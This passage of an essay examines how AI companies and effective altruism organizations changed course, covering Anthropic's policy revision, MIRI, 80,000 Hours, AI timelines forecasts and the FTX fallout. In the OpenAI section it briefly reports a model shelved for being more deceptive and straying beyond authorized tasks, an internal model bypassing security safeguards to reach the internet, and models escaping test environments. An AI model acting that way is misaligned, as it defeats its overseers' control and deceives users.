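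The calculation assumes that the company applies the rule honestly. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, so a strict promise about what would happen next gave it a reason to conclude that the model had not. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, the old policy did less to prevent biased judgment than its supporters hoped, because it moved the bias to the decision about the threshold. This is an argument against letting a company judge whether its own conditions have been met, rather than against binding promises in general.

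Chris Painter of METR also worried that if each case is judged separately, danger might grow a little with each model without any single increase prompting alarm. A threshold gives people a point at which to stop and ask whether to continue. Risk Reports every few months could serve the same purpose, but only if someone is prepared to treat a bad one as a reason to stop.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and preferred that it say so honestly rather than make a promise it would break. But they pointed out that a real pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that releasing a model with a report admitting unacceptable risk would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new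 reports.

### How to tell learning from retreat

Anthropic's explanation does little to show which account is right, because a company giving way to its competitors would probably give a similar explanation and might believe it. The two accounts differ more in their predictions about when the change would happen, what the company would keep, and what it would do later.

The timing is ambiguous. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, well before Anthropic reached the thresholds with the most demanding requirements, which suggests that he was not just reacting to the burden of meeting them. But Anthropic adopted the change when it was getting close to those thresholds. It also dropped the threshold about entry-level researchers two weeks after saying that it was becoming hard to rule out that the threshold had been reached. Version 3.0 replaced it with a single, higher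 threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

The company's reasons also vary. Karnofsky says the change was mainly about fixing design flaws, whereas Williams and Freund read the policy itself as justifying the change mainly by competition. A company that wanted only to fix design flaws could have kept more promises that didn't have them. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing especially capable models. These would have been easy to include, so their absence is slight evidence of retreat. But Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones if it could do so at similar cost.

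If the obstacle was really that governments and rivals would not act, Anthropic should have pressed them to. Mowshowitz thought it was doing too little, as did Williams and Freund. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since called for laws on risk assessment, testing and the pace of AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also repeated that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay came out in late November, after an election that had already made such laws more likely, so his call is less impressive than it would have been in February.

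Karnofsky's claim that removing the penalty would make it easier to report danger has also had one test under the new policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", meaning the one for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said that model had probably not reached the threshold.

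On Karnofsky's reading, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown after a finding like this. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. Anthropic made the finding early and on uncertain evidence, much as Karnofsky would have predicted. But there are other reasons it could also have done so: its models had improved a great deal in nine months, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. We would need to know whether Anthropic would have reported the same finding when doing so could still have required a pause or slowdown.

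### OpenAI's standards and the delays of late 2026

OpenAI had also left itself room to relax its commitments. In April 2025 it updated its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had much the same escape clause, but OpenAI's was more prominent.

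A company with such a clause can still hold to a standard. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

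OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market, which is better evidence than any policy document. But this was an easier case than the ones that troubled Anthropic. The tests found bad behaviour in the model itself, whereas a biology test leaves people to guess what a stranger might do with the answers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want a model that deceives them. And it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the sacrifice was fairly small. An outsider would also need to know whether OpenAI had released any models that fell short of the standard to judge how firm it is.

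That September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it had also held back some releases until its classifiers improved and limited its own staff's use of one model. It plans to try waiting 14 days after training a leading model before using it to improve the next one, though Amodei thinks a law might require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had made no promise that required any of this, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays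 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

In April, Mowshowitz had written that if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he would have been wrong about the company, and he promised to say so. Few people in this dispute have made their views so easy to test. Anthropic's six-week pause is probably too short to meet his condition, and its cost to the company is unclear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had just raised $81 billion by going public, which makes a delay easier to afford, and was facing protests and growing criticism from AI safety groups. But it was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.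 That is harder to explain as a gesture, because those people would otherwise be helping Anthropic compete.

The delays are also relevant to Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would treat a unilateral slowdown as an opportunity. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how intelligent AI should become. They may have been planning it for some time, and OpenAI had delayed its own training two months earlier. Still, both companies were now slowing some of their work for safety reasons, which Karnofsky had thought unlikely in February. Since then, the political climate had changed, and the evidence of danger had grown after several companies' models escaped from their test environments over the summer.

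Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company will decide for itself whether it has met that condition, as it did under the old policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy when it updated the page on December 2, so it had not yet issued a new version of the policy to accompany the new restraints. If a rival releases a better model over the winter and Anthropic waits anyway, that will be stronger evidence than the original six-week delay.

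## Public changes of strategy and how they were received

Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy are hard to judge because the company had so much money at stake. Three nonprofits have also changed course in public since 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prioritized campaigning for a halt to advanced AI over the research it was known for. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, narrowed its focus to AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pushed its forecast dates later after publishing a widely read scenario. These cases show that lock-in is not inevitable, but critics think at least two of the changes were mistakes.

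### MIRI's move from research to policy

MIRI had reversed its strategy before. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) recalled that its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe.

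In 2017 MIRI began a largely secret research programme to find a way to build advanced AI that would be easier to align than ordinary machine learning. By December 2019 MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the theory, MIRI's execution of the project, or the difficulty of the subject.

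Soares had been especially excited about this work, so self-justification should have made the failure hard for him to admit. MIRI could also have hidden it from its donors, who had given about $6.4 million that year but couldn't see most of the research. MIRI told them about the failure anyway. It also held no fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted firmer plans first.

MIRI took three more years to find a new strategy. It spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, then changed its mind about policy for two reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which suggested that research had even less time to succeed. The public and policymakers were also more willing to listen. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The majority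 leader opened a Senate forum on AI by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in January 2024 that the organization would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Bourgon wrote that these efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

The announcement included a footnote with a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager. She thought research was MIRI's longer-run advantage, and that MIRI would achieve more by giving AI companies and government advisers better technical arguments than by hoping for substantial regulation within three years. Publishing an objection alongside a decision makes it easier for other staff to voice doubts.

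MIRI also said in January that it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. But it announced in its June 2024 newsletter that its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of intelligent agents, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope that this kind of work would produce results in time. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process had taken up much of the time for research in the first half of the year, and that grant and job applications took up still more. Demski also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting it off from feedback.

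### Praise and objections

Readers of MIRI's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum were mostly encouraging. One wrote that the new strategy was "what I've hoped MIRI would do for a while", and another admired the "epistemic humility" it must have taken. A critic called the change "probably a net negative", predicting that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

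Some of the most serious criticism in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's 2024 update came from Wei Dai, who had argued since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly. Wei Dai now thought MIRI was probably overconfident in the opposite direction, about how hard alignment was. Another commenter said that 10 or 20 people had tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, and doubted that their failure was strong evidence that nobody could succeed.

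Wei Dai also worried that if MIRI publicly called alignment hopeless and researchers then seemed to make progress, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A defender of MIRI's approach answered that MIRI should say what it believes and accept the consequences of bad predictions. If researchers made major progress, MIRI should acknowledge this as a reason to be less confident in a shutdown.

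MIRI's 2024 update said that the organization wanted to follow the maxim "keep your identity small", so that it could drop any belief that turned out to be wrong. That may be harder than it sounds, because MIRI has since attached itself to a much more public belief than the research programme it dropped in 2020. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the goal as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and Yudkowsky and Soares then published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

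MIRI's finances have recovered from an uncertain start. At the end of 2024, it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but did not know how many of its previous funders would support the new strategy (MIRI, 2024). It also had less of a track record to show them. When people asked about past results during its 2025 fundraiser, a staff member replied that, apart from the book and its publicity, these were a poor guide because MIRI was doing things it had never done before.

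The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This was well short of the $6 million target but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. Previous donors gave 62% of the money from individuals, though the figures don't show how many other previous donors had stopped giving. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled overall. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, which gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

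### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

On March 20, 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The organization would keep its existing articles on topics such as factory farming and global health online, but would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would also do less to build the effective altruism community.

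80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people had a better chance of influencing AGI before laws and norms were settled. It had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the change in strategy was mainly an attempt to bring its work into line with what it already believed. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, said the organization had been talking about the change for more than a year.

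People outside the organization had less warning. In *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer to effective altruism thought the change might be justified but was wary of the "lack of transparency and input". Another reader complained that the announcement barely discussed the likely damage to the community, which made a carefully considered decision look rash. The head of the organization's web programme, who had reviewed it, agreed that it should have shown more awareness of the downsides.

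A commenter called Rocky found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organization. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for broad career advice and start a separate AI project, because newer groups couldn't soon match the trust and recognition it had built over thirteen years. 80,000 Hours replied that a separate website was still possible, but that it had to decide how to use the staff and resources it already had.

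Another critic, who worked full-time on AI, still thought central effective altruism organizations should not "go all-in on a single cause". The critic cited a survey in which about 30% of people in the movement said they would not have joined if it had not focused on their own top cause. The critic also noted that evidence that AGI will arrive sooner is not necessarily evidence that it is more likely to cause a catastrophe, so someone could accept everything 80,000 Hours said about timing and reasonably disagree about what to do.

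Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, answered a different criticism, that the organization was "effectively saying the analysis is done". Koehler said that people who want to do good have always needed some nearer goal. The Centre for Effective Altruism was also supportive, though it had chosen to keep promoting the movement's general principles. Its chief of staff thought 80,000 Hours was right to respond to new information, even if the two organizations might disagree about the details.

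80,000 Hours admitted it was "taking a bet". It planned to work out what signs would show that the strategy was failing, but said it would need fairly strong reasons to change its overall approach. A reader, untanglerfish, asked for a firmer commitment, such as a promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030.

The change does not seem to have hurt 80,000 Hours as an organization. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported that it had grown to 50 staff and would publish a new edition of its career guide with Penguin Random House. But critics had complained that some people would now never find their way into other useful careers, and neither fact addresses that complaint. To test it, someone would have to compare the careers people chose because of the new advice with those they would have chosen under the old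 advice.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass humans. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a member of the team, told readers not to take the date too literally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the key developments, but by the time of publication he gave only a 50% chance that they would happen by 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

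In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving, was 2028. He then moved it to the end of 2029 in August and to December 2030 the following January. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the team's forecasting model and the results of a new one.

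Several newspapers reported the change, including the Guardian, under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained that some articles wrongly implied it had been confident about 2027. Some had also compared its old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but counting from 2027 makes the shift look a year longer.

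The same post lists Kokotajlo's estimates back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. Few forecasters publish such a record, which lets outsiders check how well they update. Nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecaster's next revision will go. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier every time it changed between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027, and then moved later four times in a row starting in February 2025. He may have been moving too little each time. But a forecast of when something will happen should drift later as time passes without it happening, and some of the four later moves were small. By the summer of 2026 the team's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

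After these revisions, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so the claim behind 80,000 Hours' bet, that AGI is "plausible" by then, still held. It would also hold at 20%, so 80,000 Hours can't use it to decide when to reconsider.

### Why the reactions were fairly mild

The three changes compare as follows:

| | MIRI | 80,000 Hours | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
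| Announced | January 2024 | March 2025 | In stages, 2025–26 |
| Gave up | Research as its top priority | New work on most other causes | Its earlier dates |
| Main reason | Slow research, more receptive public | AGI plausible by 2030 | Slower progress, revised models |
| First doubt to announcement | About four years | Over a year | Months at most |
| Main objection | Overconfident, neglects research | Too narrow, hard to undo | Press treated it as a retreat |
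| Afterwards | Reserves roughly tripled | Grew to 50 staff | Effect on funding unclear |

All three organizations attributed their changes to new information. The 2012 experiment on presidents who back down suggests that giving this reason helps, but these cases can't confirm it, because there is no similar organization that changed course without giving such a reason. Critics of MIRI and 80,000 Hours mostly accepted the new information but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. The AI Futures Project still received unflattering headlines after citing evidence.

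Reception seems to depend more on whether a change moves towards what the audience already thinks. Everyone who read MIRI's announcement saw the same reasons, but the warmest praise came from people who already wanted to slow AI down, and much of the criticism came from people who valued technical research. Likewise, many of 80,000 Hours' critics cared about the causes it was leaving. There were exceptions, such as the critic who worked on AI. Another reader thought MIRI was making "a really bad move" by dropping the Agent Foundations team and drafted an open letter, but decided after talking to the team that its members would be better off independent.

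If this explanation is right, a mild reception is weak evidence of whether a change was wise. The reception may also depend on very few people. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI was almost three times the total its fundraiser had brought in, so one person's agreement could outweigh hundreds of objections.

Advance warning is the weakest of the three explanations. MIRI had said in 2020 that it was looking for a new strategy, which may have softened the news. But 80,000 Hours had put AI first for nine years, and Rocky still felt that the organization of "even just yesterday" had disappeared. The AI Futures Project gave the clearest warning, before its scenario became famous, yet journalists still reported the later dates as a retreat from 2027. Only close readers had seen the caveat, since most people knew just the title.

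All of this evidence comes from organizations that chose to announce a change and survived it, so it may understate how much organizations would typically lose by changing course. Suppose ten organizations doubt their strategies, and changing course would lose five of them 10% of their donations and the other five 50%. If they can predict their losses, and only those that would lose less than 20% go ahead, observers will see five reversals with a 10% loss each, even though the average loss across all ten would have been 30%. The evidence also omits organizations that quietly stopped mentioning an old position and people who left without posting a comment.

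MIRI and 80,000 Hours could also choose when to make their announcements. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the effective altruism organizations that had taken its founder's money had to respond whether or not they were ready.

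## How effective altruism organizations responded to the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism took shape about 15 years ago, and its donors now fund much of the work on AI safety. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants for 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health has received much more than AI for many years. Both claims could be true, because Jacobin's figure covers one funder in one year.

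Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors in 2022. He publicly identified with "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate, and became the movement's public face. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. It had lent customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, which lost them. *To what extent & how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* cites an estimate of $8 to $10 billion in lost funds. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

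FTX's collapse affected the centre of the effective altruism movement through Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that legally housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two trustees of the British charity also had roles at FTX's charitable foundation. Nick Beckstead was the foundation's chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, was an unpaid adviser. If identity lock-in makes failures hard to examine, FTX's collapse should have been especially hard for the movement to examine.

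### Silence on legal advice

Within days of the collapse, the staff of FTX's grantmaking fund had resigned, and MacAskill, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism had published statements. Other prominent members of the movement condemned the fraud. But condemning it did not require anyone to ask why the movement had promoted Bankman-Fried.

Many of the people who knew most soon went quiet. In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures required its staff and trustees to get central approval for any public comment about FTX. In February 2023, it narrowed the rule to comments on its own legal structure and relationship with FTX. Robinson (2024) explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that lawyers had strongly and repeatedly warned against public statements because opponents in a lawsuit could use them. At first, Effective Ventures didn't know how much FTX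 money it held. A frank statement by one project could also have cost all the others money, because they shared legal entities. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it.

Legal risk also made it harder for people to learn from each other in private. Managers worried that explaining the situation to their staff could waive legal privilege, which lets an organization keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

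Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, is unsure whether the policy was a mistake. It may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but he thinks it "seriously worsened community sense-making" and reduced trust in leaders. He and his colleagues were fairly confident at the time that it was too strict. When they pressed the lawyers for reasons, they often found the advice was too broad, but they rarely had time to press, so some of the silence came from overwork rather than legal necessity.

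### What the investigations looked for

Shortly after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz's team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It finished in September 2023, and that December *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) reported in a single sentence that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed that the announcement was accurate. Effective Ventures published no further details because doing so could have exposed confidential statements and waived legal privilege. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

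This is good evidence that nobody there was complicit. But it doesn't show whether leaders ignored signs that Bankman-Fried was dishonest or reckless, because Mintz would probably have reported the same thing either way.

Robinson says Effective Ventures wanted to prepare for lawsuits, show the British regulator that it took the problem seriously, and find out whether anyone should lose a position of influence. Others doubted that it had learned much about its own mistakes. Bensinger (2024) reports in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* that Oliver Habryka said he had seen documents in which staff at the Centre called the investigation unhelpful for reflection and reform.

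The Charity Commission, the charity's regulator, ran its inquiry from December 19, 2022 to May 22, 2024. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money. It also found that people could not always tell whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation. The charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse, and had not consistently followed its own financial rules as its income grew.

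The British charity's post about the report mostly quoted the favourable findings. A commenter under *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* gave a "slightly less rosy picture" by quoting the less favourable ones. The commenter found it frustrating that a movement based partly on criticizing ineffective charities had lacked basic controls at one of its core organizations.

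Neither investigation publicly explained why so many people had trusted Bankman-Fried. Mintz may have looked into it, but outsiders can't read any findings it made, so they can't learn from them.

### Whether anyone should have seen it coming

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American charity's board in 2023. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), she alleged that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations. She called for an external investigation with public results. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2024) made the same request. It cited warnings in a Slack channel for the movement's leaders and noted that nobody had publicly disputed that the warnings existed.

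Bensinger also wanted a public postmortem, but warned the movement against accepting too much blame. Huge numbers of people who stood to lose money if FTX was a fraud had also missed it. This is strong evidence that a charity could not have been expected to uncover the fraud. It is weaker evidence that the movement could not have been expected to act on the warnings, because most of FTX's customers had never heard from the people who left Alameda in 2018, some of them partly over concerns about its ethics and risk management.

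One of Kagan's commenters expected an investigation to be boring, because rumours are a poor way to detect fraud and the movement shouldn't rely on them in future, whatever had happened with FTX. Someone else objected that "rumour" was misleading, because former colleagues' reports included specific instances of serious dishonesty that they had seen themselves.

Reports of specific lies are stronger evidence of fraud than a rumour of overconfidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of very large donors are committing serious fraud. If a rumour that a donor is overconfident is 1.5 times as likely when the donor is a fraudster, it raises the estimate to only 7%. If several former colleagues describe specific lies, and such reports are six times as likely about a fraudster, the estimate rises from 5% to 24%. The donor is still probably innocent, but a movement should want an audit before making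 that person its best-known example.

The commenter who dismissed rumours also cited a book arguing that character poorly predicts who commits white-collar crime. If the book is right, six is too high. A postmortem could establish which reports leaders had received and what they did about them, though it could not settle the correct number.

### The case against a public inquiry

In the discussion of *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, someone complained that leaders who considered the matter closed should say so publicly and explain why. Robinson did this in October 2024. He argued that courts and journalists had already published a great deal and anything new would have to come from people with little reason to cooperate. An investigator would probably have to promise anonymity, which would make the findings less convincing. Skeptics would not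 trust an investigator from inside the movement, and he doubted that an outsider would understand it well enough.

Robinson distinguished between an inquiry meant to restore trust by identifying who was at fault and one meant to improve how the movement works. His point about anonymity is a much stronger objection to the first kind than to the second. A report that leaders had received four specific warnings and passed on none of them would be useful even if it named no one.

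A more general objection is cost. One of Bensinger's commenters guessed that a thorough inquiry would take perhaps 100 interviews and a year of one person's work. That would probably cost less than the Mintz investigation, though legal fees might add a lot. The same commenter suspected nobody had done it because nobody thought it was their job. In November 2023, three members of the community listed a comprehensive investigation among the projects they would like to see, but said they lacked the capacity to do it.

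### Legal caution or self-protection

Some people started talking about FTX once the legal danger had passed, as we would expect if lawyers were the main obstacle. Effective Ventures settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate in December 2023, and a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024. MacAskill discussed FTX on podcasts and published his reflections that April, which fits his claim that lawyers had held him back.

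But no wider inquiry followed. The reasons Robinson gave that October were mostly about cost and the low chance of success. A person involved in the early response had given Bensinger a similar explanation. This person thought leaders were reluctant because they were exhausted, and because many believed they already knew what had happened and didn't find it very interesting. In this person's view, the reluctance had little to do with protecting reputations.

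Kagan's account is harsher, but both accounts describe leaders who did not want to investigate further. People who feel sure of the explanation have little reason to pay for an inquiry, even if they have nothing to hide, but they would feel just as sure if they had misunderstood the failure.

Robinson joined Effective Ventures after the collapse, so he had no earlier decisions there to defend. He worried that publicizing leaders' errors of judgment too freely could make them overcautious, and he thought public accountability was more appropriate for clear ill intent. His position is reasonable, but it would also spare leaders embarrassment. The evidence that could best distinguish concern about overcaution from a wish to avoid embarrassment is in the documents Effective Ventures has kept private.

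Silence may not have done much for the movement's reputation with the general public anyway, since the people who noticed the silence were mostly the movement's own members. In a survey discussed under *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 18 of the 233 people who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had come across it.

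### What changed

Effective Ventures changed its conduct a great deal. It paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission reported a payment of $4,246,503. In *habryka's quick takes*, habryka thought this conflicted with the larger figure. The two figures are consistent if the Commission counted only the British charity's payment and the American charity paid the other $22.54 million.

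The charities also hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. They had reason to, because some projects had spent money in 2022 that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* shows that the British charity filed its 2022 annual return 159 days late and its next two on time. Trustees must now declare any conflicts of interest whenever they vote. Robinson worries that they may now excuse themselves from decisions too often.

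Every trustee who was on either board at the time of the collapse has since left. Some were burned out, and some could contribute little because they had to stay out of anything related to FTX. Those who left included both the trustees with ties to FTX and Kagan, who wanted a fuller inquiry.

Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000. At least one project has decided not to ask someone for money as a result. Robinson supports the checks but doubts they would have exposed FTX, because the screening tool relies mainly on legal investigations and past reports of misconduct. He thinks catching the fraud would have required at least a financial audit by experts.

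In December 2023 Effective Ventures also announced that all its projects would become independent, so that one project's legal trouble would no longer threaten the rest. This should make it easier for each project to speak openly in the next crisis. Giving What We Can left on August 31, 2024. 80,000 Hours has left too, but *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards* lists trustees who work at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, so some people still hold roles at more than one organization. The Centre planned to leave in July 2025, but was still part of Effective Ventures in early 2026.

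Most of these reforms corrected administrative weaknesses that the crisis had exposed, but those weaknesses were not why people had trusted Bankman-Fried. Robinson says many of the reforms would have been wise anyway. The rules on donors and conflicts of interest are closer to the critics' concerns, but without a public account of what went wrong, it is hard to know whether they address the right mistakes.

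Robinson's own lessons show the difficulty. He concluded that the movement's organizations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. A commenter who had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts replied that they had listed every major problem they knew of there to see whether such experts had helped. They found that outsiders had done better in some cases and worse in about as many others. A second person did the same and also got mixed results. Another commenter pointed out that experts brought in during a crisis may do worse than those hired before it, so the lists do not refute Robinson. Because the lists were private, other organizations trying to learn from the crisis have only the conclusions.

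Some individuals did explain their reasoning in public. In *My updates after FTX*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, listed the views he had changed and some he had not. Lists like this let readers check whether someone's later actions match what they said they had learned.

### What members thought

In December 2022 the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 members of the effective altruism movement (*FTX Community Response Survey Results*). On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse, and 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Still, 47% thought the community had responded well so far, while 21% disagreed.

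Among members, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organizations, but only 25% said the same about its principles. This difference could be sensible, since one donor's fraud is very weak evidence about whether malaria nets save lives. However, some of Bensinger's commenters thought Bankman-Fried's willingness to take enormous risks came partly from the movement's emphasis on maximizing expected value. If they are right, the principles deserved some scrutiny too. Members who prioritized risks such as advanced AI were less concerned and trusted the central organizations more.

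A year later, Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people and found that average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 to 6.77 (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*). Of those surveyed, 46% wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26% disagreed. The survey opened two days before Effective Ventures announced its settlement and plans to separate, so some people may have answered without knowing about either. Neither survey could reach many of those who had left in disgust, so both probably understate the damage.

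Among people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important one, while 20% named the movement's leadership. About 31% of everyone surveyed had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its projects or ideas. They may have found dropping the name easier than changing their minds, but some were probably just avoiding bad publicity.

The movement has since recovered. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*, a report on 2025, says that participation in the Centre's programmes grew by 20 to 25% and that morale was much higher than in 2023 and 2024. In November 2026, the month a Netflix series brought FTX back to public attention, Robinson said, "We're on an up right now." People may have come back because the movement learned from FTX, because the scandal faded, or because they had become more worried about AI.

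The Centre still lists dependence on a single funder as a risk. Anthropic's stock market listing may soon give the movement several new donors as large as Bankman-Fried once was, and many of them will share the movement's ideas and have friends in its organizations. If those organizations ask such donors for an independent audit, or turn one down after a credible warning, that will be better evidence that they have learned than their growth is.

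## Success and kill criteria set in advance

People usually prefer some explanations of a failure to others. An organization can reduce this bias by writing down success and kill criteria before it has any results. A success criterion is a result that will count as the project working. A kill criterion is a result and a date at which the organization will stop or change the project.

Suppose an advocacy group campaigns for an AI law. By June the bill has three sponsors, newspapers have published 40 articles about it, and the governor's office has refused a meeting. Without a target set in advance, the group could call this a success or a failure. If it wrote in January that it needed six sponsors by June, it can still be pleased about the articles, but it can't easily claim they were the goal.

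A criterion can also make stopping less embarrassing. Without one, a director who wants to end a campaign has to raise the subject and, in effect, admit a mistake. If the board has known since January that the campaign might end in June, the director is carrying out a plan that everyone approved, and anyone who wants to continue has to argue for continuing. If the group also tells donors the criterion, it has less reason to hide a failure, because donors will ask in June how many sponsors it found.

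### What happened when scientists had to commit first

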